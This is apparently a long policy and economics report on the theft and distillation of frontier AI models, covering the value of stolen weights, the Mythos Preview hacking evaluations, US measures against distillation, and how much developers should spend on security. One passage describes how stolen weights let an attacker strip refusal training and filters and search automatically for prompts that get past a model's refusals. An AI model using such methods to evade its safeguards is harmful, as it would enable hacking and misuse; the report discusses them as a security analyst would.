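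Selling access to a stolen model is also difficult. The seller has to advertise without attracting the developer's attention and compete with legal models that are nearly as good. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its latest model, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 58 for Opus 5.5. Few customers would have risked buying stolen access to Fable 5.1 when they could legally rent a model that scored slightly higher.

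A thief could sell the file itself, but the first buyer could resell it or post it online, so the price would drop sharply after one or two sales. The thief would also get no later versions or bug fixes from the developer.

### How quickly the advantage disappears

A stolen model works as well a year after the theft as it did on the first day, but it loses some of its advantage over models that anyone can download for free.

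*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

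A person who stole Fable 5.1 on its release date would therefore have had 64 days before a model with the same score became free. Anyone who stole it earlier would have had longer, since labs may have private models that reach a given score before public ones do.

Other estimates of the gap vary with the kind of test. Epoch AI tracks general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the gap for hacking, as has Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI.

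| Estimate | Type of test | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models score well on public tests partly because they were trained for them. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of how long a stolen model stays ahead in ordinary work.

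To see what this does to the value of a theft, suppose that a stolen model brings in $10 million a month after running costs, until an equally good model is free to download. The thief steals it on its release date and needs a month to get it running. If *B* is the monthly benefit, *L* the lead in months and *d* the delay, the total is

*B* × (*L* − *d*)

With a lead of six months, this comes to $50 million. Halving the lead to three months reduces the total to $20 million, a fall of 60%, because setup takes a month either way. The fall is steeper if the benefit shrinks steadily as open-weight models catch up, instead of stopping all at once.

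| Assumption | Total with a 6-month lead | Total with a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant benefit, no delay | $60 million | $30 million |
| Constant benefit, one-month delay | $50 million | $20 million |
| Shrinking benefit, one-month delay | $20.8 million | $6.7 million |

If the theft cost $15 million, the thief in the last row would profit by $5.8 million with a six-month lead but lose $8.3 million with a three-month lead. Every good open-weight release therefore makes weight theft less attractive by shortening the lead. It does less to deter a thief who wants a model for hacking, because open-weight models are further behind in that field.

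### What makes a stolen file worth more

A thief who can train models doesn't have to wait for the developer's updates. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, on the same base model as June's GLM-5.2, and it says every improvement came from post-training, according to SemiAnalysis. Another lab could improve a stolen base model this way, much as Mistral lawfully did with Llama 2. If the extra training extended a three-month lead to five months, the total benefit would double from $20 million to $40 million, minus the cost of the training, assuming a constant monthly benefit and a one-month delay.

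A thief can also use a stolen model in ways the developer blocks for customers. Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests during post-training, and they run separate filters on their own servers. The thief can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the filters. The Decoder reported that when AISI turned off such safeguards on American models, it found hacking abilities that were almost impossible to reach through the public versions.

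The weights are also useful for attacking the original model. An attacker who has them can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the model's chance of refusing, and search automatically for prompts that get past its refusal training. Some of those prompts may also work on the version the developer sells. A foreign military could look for inputs that mislead systems its adversary has built on the model.

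A state doesn't need customers or thousands of chips to benefit from leaked weights or a restricted model, and a few months' lead may be enough for the operation it is planning.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before other models became as capable. It called this program Project Glasswing and backed it with up to $100 million in API credits.

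The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said it used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing." Outside tests are therefore better evidence of the model's value to a thief than Anthropic's own announcement.

AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full takeover takes 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude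 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also took over a second network that no model had beaten before.

The simulated networks were easier targets than most large companies would be, because no staff were watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against good defenses.

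Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished between finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. On an index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

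The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

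A thief would therefore gain most from the model's ability to write exploits, which is also where open-weight models fall furthest short. When the US standards agency NIST had Kimi K3 write exploits for 41 known flaws, none of the exploits let an attacker run their own programs on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

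Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on the CyberGym benchmark. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares it with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in June.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
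| CyberGym (crashing a program through a known flaw) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (how far an exploit gets) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

The near tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI thinks the best models have already reached the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. Mythos 5 was far ahead on the other two benchmarks, so in August a state with GLM-5.3 would still have gained a good deal from stealing Anthropic's model.

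### The unauthorized access in April

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had used it on the day of the announcement. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group reportedly included someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor and located the model with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor.

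According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, but not for hacking, and backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had spread further or affected its own core systems.

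The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each have one chance in a thousand of letting an outsider in, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. Lindner also said that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and the claim doesn't follow from the incident because, although a well-funded spy agency is more capable than a group of hobbyists, this group had a member with legitimate access.

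### Why withholding a model raises the reward for stealing it

When a lab sells access to a model, anyone can pay to use it, through a proxy network if necessary, so stealing the weights adds only private, unrestricted use. A thief gains more by stealing a model the lab has withheld, because the next best option is a weaker model.

In this invented example, an intelligence service would get $100 million of use out of a stolen hacking model.

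| How the lab offers the model | Value of the best alternative | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|
| On sale with all its abilities | $80 million | $20 million |
| On sale with filters that block hacking | $30 million | $70 million |
| Withheld | $25 million | $75 million |

The weights are the same in all three rows. Effective filters raise the reward for theft almost as much as withholding the model does, because they also keep customers from using the model's most valuable ability. Anthropic later released models of the same class with safeguards against misuse, but a stolen copy without those safeguards would still have been worth much more to a hacker than an ordinary account.

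Withholding or filtering a model also blocks distillation, the cheaper way to copy it. Anthropic's filters stop advanced hacking requests, so a rival that distills Claude collects few examples of that skill. The Decoder suggested this could explain why Kimi K3 scored close to the leading models on ordinary benchmarks but far below them on exploits. A government that can't buy access to the ability or distill it may decide the weights are worth stealing. When a developer announces that a model is too dangerous to sell, it also helps spy agencies choose which weights to target.

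Theft also becomes harder if fewer people and computers handle the model. In the example, withholding the model multiplies the gain from theft by 3.75, so the thief's chance of success would have to fall to about a quarter of what it was to cancel this out. Restricting the number of customers probably doesn't lower it that much, because customers never have the weights, and much the same engineers can reach the file whether 40 companies or 40 million individuals use the model. A small release does need fewer servers, though, and so fewer copies of the file, which helps somewhat.

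None of this makes it a mistake to restrict Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had sold the model without safeguards, criminals and foreign governments could have paid to use its hacking ability immediately, without stealing anything. But a lab that withholds a model for this reason has to guard the weights more carefully than those of a model it sells without restriction. Otherwise, the most capable attackers may steal the model while everyone else is kept from using it.

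The extra reward for stealing a restricted model lasts until somebody publishes a comparable one. Axios noted that Chinese labs were tuning open-weight models for hacking tasks while some American labs delayed releases over security risks. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Epoch AI had judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview. If these results carry over to real attacks, a thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have had about seven months before Moonshot published a similar model in November.

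In seven months, an intelligence service could use the stolen model to break into networks and install backdoors that could keep working after the model's abilities had become ordinary.

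## US government measures against distillation

Breaking into a lab to steal its model weights is a crime under laws that long predate chatbots. Those laws fit distillation poorly because the copier collects answers that the lab sells to customers who accept its terms. During 2026, officials and members of Congress tried to address this problem, and by early December they had produced a White House memorandum, a joint advisory from three agencies, several bills and a new rule on chips. Only the chip rule put binding limits on companies, and it applied to Chinese firms whether or not they had copied anything.

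### The April memorandum and the September advisory

On April 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models." He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale copying but named no companies, Defense One (2026) reported.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios promised that the government would tell AI companies who was copying their models and how, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable for the copying. He also acknowledged that the copies don't fully match the originals, although they can come close on some benchmarks at a lower cost.

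The memorandum took effect immediately, but it created no crime or penalty, and exploring measures did not commit the administration to adopting any. The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models, including from Chinese distillation, in a wider memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

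In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share their findings with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The advice is voluntary, and following it gives companies no legal protection, so a customer who received an altered answer by mistake could still sue.

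Labs already have reasons to look for distillers, so the government can probably help most by sharing information. An intelligence agency may know which company is behind the payment card and IP address that a lab sees.

### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious bill is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 on April 22. The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists passage by the full House as pending. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected carrying out the bill to cost about $35 million through 2031.

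The bill as introduced would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" or run networks of fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names on its website. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a license to receive certain American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

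The required Entity List vote covers only companies that officials identify after the first assessment. This gives labs a reason to stop distilling, because a lab that stopped in time could avoid the vote. The president could still freeze its assets over earlier distillation.

The definition of an attack is much broader than the conduct Anthropic described. It covers anyone who, without authorization, extracts a closed model's abilities to train another model and in doing so gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Breaking the terms is enough on its own, and a private company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes, so it would partly control who is exposed to federal sanctions.

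According to Yam News, a Taiwanese site, critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That definition would still cover most of the alleged campaigns. But it would miss a company that buys logged transcripts from a middleman, as SenseTime allegedly did, unless Congress also covered buyers who know where the data came from.

The critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each listing. Under the bill as introduced, officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its requests, much as Anthropic did. But they couldn't publish a lab's confidential information without the lab's permission, so they might publicly list a company because of logs it had never seen.

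In October, two House members proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. A Senate bill, S. 5105, would let labs share warnings about attackers with less fear of antitrust suits.

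### How the measures change the taker's calculation

As before, a copier's expected net gain is *pV* − *C* − *qF*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success, *C* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *F* is the penalty. Most of the measures so far affect *p*.

| Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Directs federal agencies | In effect since April 23 | Lowers *p* if agencies share useful warnings |
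| Advisory: detection and shared intelligence | Voluntary | Published in September | Lowers *p* and raises *C* |
| Advisory: altered answers | Voluntary | Published in September | Lowers *V* |
| H.R. 8283 | None until enacted | Approved by committee | Would raise *q* and *F* |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | None until enacted, then voluntary standards | Announced in October | Would lower *p* |
| S. 5105 | None until enacted | Introduced in July | Would lower *p* |
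| Chip rule | Binding | In force since November 19 | Makes training on copied data more expensive |

In the earlier startup example, distillation was worth $15 million more than using an open-weight model, after subtracting an expected penalty of $5 million (a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty). To make the open-weight model the better choice, the government would have to raise the expected penalty above $20 million. It could raise the chance of punishment above 40%, or keep the chance at 10% and raise the penalty above $200 million.

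### Leverage over companies in China

American courts have little power over a company whose staff, offices and bank accounts are all in China. Prosecutors can charge its engineers but can't easily arrest them, and a lab that won damages would probably have to ask a Chinese court to collect the money. The United States can therefore penalize the company mainly by restricting its access to things such as chips, cloud computing, investment and customers.

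Just Security proposed in March that the Commerce Department start by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuse licenses to supply them. The standard of proof is low, since officials need only "reasonable cause to believe," based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. However, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. There also appears to have been no public prosecution for distillation. The October sanctions on five firms tied to Linwei Ding concerned copied documents rather than distillation.

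Z.ai's record gives reason to doubt that a listing alone would stop distillation. The Commerce Department put the company, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. By mid-2026, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from American models. The threat of being listed can't deter a company that is already on the list, but Z.ai might stop if doing so would get it removed. For this reason, Just Security recommends that each penalty come with clear conditions for lifting it.

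Companies can also get around a listing by renting chips abroad or by setting up a new subsidiary, which some listed Chinese firms have done within weeks. A Commerce Department rule extends restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

The president could go further by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that lets him restrict dealings with foreigners. He could then bar American cloud companies from renting computing power to the labs for training. The Treasury can also bar Americans from investing in a company by adding it to a separate list, which would matter to MiniMax and Z.ai because their shares trade in Hong Kong. The most severe option would be to freeze a lab's assets and cut off nearly all its business with Americans.

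Just Security also suggests sanctions on individual executives and engineers, and on the operators of proxy networks. These sanctions are small in scale but might be more effective than expected, because an engineer who hopes to work abroad has more to lose personally from a frozen bank account than from a restriction on her employer.

Sanctions would also hurt Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and businesses with products built on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. China could restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States can't easily replace. If the labs think Washington is too worried about retaliation to act, they will estimate that *q* is near zero, however large the threatened penalty is.

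### The November chip rule

Chinese labs that can't import Nvidia's best processors could get around export controls by renting them in a data center in another country. In November, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap by restricting sales of AI chips to outside data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requiring licenses for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

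The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports early signs of the effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

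This is some of the best public evidence that the labs' defenses are slowing copiers down. But it is a single anonymous account of one delay, and large models are delayed for many reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

The chip rule could even make distillation more attractive. Suppose a lab needs $40 million of computing power to develop a skill through its own experiments, or $4 million to develop it by training on copied answers. Copying saves $36 million. If the rule triples the price of computing power, the costs rise to $120 million and $12 million, and copying saves $108 million. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) made the related point that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

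The rule also gives a lab no reason to stop copying, because its access to chips doesn't depend on whether it copies.

### Is distillation illegal?

The answer depends on how the copier got the outputs, and American courts have not settled most of the law.

Breach of contract is one of the stronger claims. Leading labs' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a developer that opened an account and did so has probably broken its agreement. In 2022, a federal court found that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake profiles its contractors had created. But hiQ later accepted a judgment of only $500,000. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and a lab that bought transcripts from a middleman may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

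A fraud claim is strong if a proxy network used stolen credit cards, but weaker if the copier lied about its identity and paid the bill. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to win a deal can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to cause a financial loss. The ruling helps prosecutors, but they would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers, or access to them, count as property.

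The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids using a computer without authorization. According to Just Security, it may fit the use of false credentials better than trade-secret law does. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are entitled to see information don't violate the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is therefore probably not liable under the act. A company that returns under a new name after Anthropic has banned it faces more legal risk, because a federal appeals court found in 2016 that the firm Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it.

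A trade-secret claim over a model's ordinary answers is weak, because the lab sells them to millions of people and the law allows reverse engineering. A claim over hidden reasoning traces is stronger, since developers try to keep them secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court accepted that a competitor could misappropriate a database by copying a huge number of insurance quotes from it, even though the public could see each one. Without seeing a rival's records, though, a lab would struggle, like xAI, to prove that the rival used its secrets.

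Copyright is probably the weakest claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and people have little control over the wording of a model's answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally give the customer any rights in an answer. A copyright claim could also conflict with the labs' own defense that training on other people's books is fair use, because a court that accepted that defense might say the same about training on Claude's answers.

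Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has urged Congress to make it a crime to distill a model intentionally in violation of its terms of service. That would remove much of the legal doubt, but it would also make breaching a private contract a crime, even for a graduate student who trained a small model on a few thousand answers.

### Antitrust law and shared warnings

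Copiers spread their requests among several labs, so the labs could catch more copiers by working together. Suppose four labs each investigate any customer that sends more than 50,000 suspicious requests a month. A copier that sends 40,000 to each lab collects 160,000 answers without being investigated, but the labs would notice if they compared their records.

But the labs are competitors, and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, as Lawfare explains. Sharing the signs of a fraudulent account would probably be lawful, because courts would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Still, Just Security cited an April Bloomberg report that labs were sharing little about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because they weren't sure what the law allowed.

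In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would do the same for AI security. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which also backs S. 5105.

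The exemption would be fairly narrow. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The company still couldn't fix prices, divide up markets or organize a boycott. The sponsors also offered the exemption in July as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces the amendment.

The amendment also may not clearly cover the cases that prompted it. It applies to model extraction by, or for the benefit of, China's government or an entity it owns, controls or directs, and to extraction that could lead to serious harms such as attacks with weapons. Moonshot is a private company, and the three agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. A lab that shared evidence about Moonshot might have to prove a closer connection to the state or show that the copying could lead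 to serious harm.

The amendment would also protect labs that agree to delay or limit a model's release for security reasons, if they notify the attorney general first. Officials have been hostile to that idea. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the labs' sincerity in seeking more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration dismissed a bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Congress could treat information sharing and release agreements separately, since labs can exchange lists of suspicious accounts without agreeing to delay or limit releases.

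If labs share lists of flagged customers, a startup that one lab wrongly flags could lose access to every leading model at once. Labs would do less harm if they shared the evidence and each made its own decision.

### China's answer and the charge of hypocrisy

Beijing has rejected the accusations at every stage. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called them unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry promised unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

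The ministry also pointed out that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This doesn't show a double standard if they had permission. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic forbids rivals from training on Claude's answers.

The more serious charge concerns the American labs' own training data, over which authors, artists and media companies are still suing them. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) called who owns the data in AI systems a fraught question.

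A lab can fairly reply that reading public web pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, but that distinction doesn't cover everything the labs did. Anthropic's settlement with authors, for example, concerned books it had allegedly taken from pirate libraries. A lab can also rightly say that one wrong doesn't excuse another, and DeepSeek's copying does nothing for the authors. That argument supports paying the authors and punishing the account fraud, but it doesn't give a lab a general right to decide who may learn from its model's answers. A law aimed at deception would be easier to defend against the charge of hypocrisy than H.R. 8283, under which breaking a lab's terms is enough.

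Critics also say that restricting outputs protects the companies already in the lead. They have a point, because the labs' terms apply to American startups and universities as well as to Moonshot. H.R. 8283 would sanction only foreign companies, but it would still protect the leading labs from some of their cheapest competitors.

Users benefit from that competition. A business that sends a billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens a month would pay $4,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of $8,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. It could also run Kimi on its own machines.

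Supporters of restrictions answer that somebody has to pay for the research that copiers use. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that China could stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, wait for the American market to falter, and then "leapfrog" the leaders. It is plausible that China could follow that closely at that cost, although recent estimates put the general gap closer to three or four months. The leapfrogging is harder to believe, because copying alone wouldn't put a lab ahead, and the lab couldn't quickly build up its own research and computing power.

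There is also little sign so far that copying has discouraged American research, since OpenAI's research spending kept growing while DeepSeek was allegedly distilling its models. But a lab under pressure from cheap rivals could cut its research later. Users would eventually lose too, because labs would develop fewer new abilities for anyone to copy.

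## How much security a developer has reason to buy

Even with government measures against copying, developers still have to protect their own weights, data and offices. A developer that thinks only of its shareholders will keep buying security as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected losses. How much it buys depends on how much of the damage from a theft it would suffer itself.

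### The Gordon–Loeb model

Two professors at the University of Maryland worked out this stopping point in general terms. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company with one set of information to protect. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company buys no further security, and *L* the loss it faces. (Strictly, *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.) If the company spends a further *z*, the chance of a breach falls to *S*(*z*). The company chooses *z* to maximize

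(*v* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*

The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely. The company should therefore stop when one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss.

"The Economics of Information Security Investment" (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) examines two families of formulas for how extra security spending reduces the chance of a breach. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without the extra spending. A developer with a 10% chance of losing $5 billion has an expected loss of $500 million, so it should spend at most $184 million.

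In the second family, some information is already too exposed to be worth protecting. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people could leak the plan that watching them all would cost too much. A research result that hundreds of engineers know may be similar, but a lab can keep its weights in a few guarded places.

The 37% limit does not always hold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but makes it worth spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised the figure to nearly 100%. This can happen when each dollar spent on security removes about the same amount of risk until none is left. If $450 million spent this way would eliminate an expected loss of $500 million, the company should spend nearly all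 of the $450 million. In every version, the best amount to spend is still less than the expected loss.

### A $5 billion loss and a $50 billion loss

Suppose that a developer would lose $5 billion if someone stole its weights, that someone is certain to try, and that the attempt has a 10% chance of success. Gordon and Loeb's first family includes the formula

*S* = *v* ÷ (*az* + 1)

where *a* measures how effective security spending is. If *a* is 1 per $100 million, the first $100 million halves the risk, and the second reduces it to a third of its original level. An extra dollar stops paying for itself when

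*vaL* ÷ (*az* + 1)² = 1, so the best *z* is (√(*vaL*) − 1) ÷ *a*

Here *vaL* is 5, and its square root is about 2.24. The best amount to spend is therefore 1.24 times $100 million, or $124 million, which leaves a 4.5% risk of theft.

Suppose the theft would cost everyone, including the developer, a total of $50 billion. The best level of spending then rises from $124 million to $607 million, which leaves a 1.4% risk of theft. The extra $483 million reduces the total expected loss by about $1.5 billion, but it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $153 million, so its shareholders would be $330 million worse off.

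All these inputs are assumptions. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to determine the probabilities, and the tenfold difference between the two losses is a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Developer's best spending | Risk left | Best spending for everyone | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $124 million | 4.5% | $607 million | 1.4% |
| Initial risk of 2% | $0 | 2% | $216 million | 0.6% |
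| Initial risk of 30% | $287 million | 7.7% | $1,125 million | 2.4% |
| Security ten times as effective | $61 million | 1.4% | $214 million | 0.4% |
| Security one-fifth as effective | $0 | 10% | $1,081 million | 3.2% |
| Second family's formula, *S* = *v*^(*az*+1) | $106 million | 0.9% | $206 million | 0.09% |

The amount of spending that is best for everyone ranges from about $200 million to $1.1 billion, which is too wide a range to base a budget on. In two rows, the developer has no reason to spend anything extra, even though the public would want it to spend hundreds of millions. The last row is more encouraging, because a selfish developer would still reduce its risk to below 1% if security is as effective as the second formula implies.

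A leading lab could afford any of these amounts. Even $607 million is only about 6% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who suffers from a theft

A developer whose weights are stolen still has a copy and can keep selling access. It loses some of its lead and perhaps some customers. If the thief uses the model to break into hospitals or power companies, those organizations and the people they serve suffer most of the damage.

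Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study of weight security, argues that market forces alone will not produce enough protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants hidden weaknesses in an AI system for use in a future war. The weaknesses would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer would have little financial reason to look for them.

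Developers also share weaknesses through common suppliers and software, as the attack on Mercor through LiteLLM showed. Suppose four labs use the same free library, and a thorough inspection would cost $20 million and save each lab $8 million in expected losses. The inspection is worth $32 million to the four labs together, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

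The public loss can, however, be smaller than the developer's. If a rival uses stolen weights to sell a cheaper product, part of the developer's loss is a gain to customers. Suppose the developer loses $5 billion, customers gain $3 billion of that through lower prices, and nobody misuses the model. The public loss is then $2 billion, and the best spending for the public is only $41 million, a third of what the developer would choose. This calculation ignores the research that labs might abandon if they expected thieves to profit from it. Still, the case for making labs spend more rests mainly on dangerous models and on thieves who would misuse them, rather than on lost sales.

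### The price of slower research

Much of the burden of security falls outside the security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found in their study of know-how that basic protections disrupt a lab little, but that stopping a capable state would change how it works. Staff might have to give up wireless internet in secure buildings, report personal relationships and accept limits on foreign travel. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret research groups, which is especially awkward in AI because researchers often combine ideas from different areas.

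Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are trying to make the highest level of security achievable. In *Security* (2025), she warned that the strict separation of information common in secret government programs would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. Government security clearances also take too long for them, and few of their engineers want to move to a data center in the desert.

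A small slowdown in research can cost more than the security equipment. If security slows a lab's research by 5% for a year, the lab ends the year about 18 days behind where it would have been. If each month of lead time is worth $500 million to the lab, that delay costs $300 million, more than twice the $124 million in the example.

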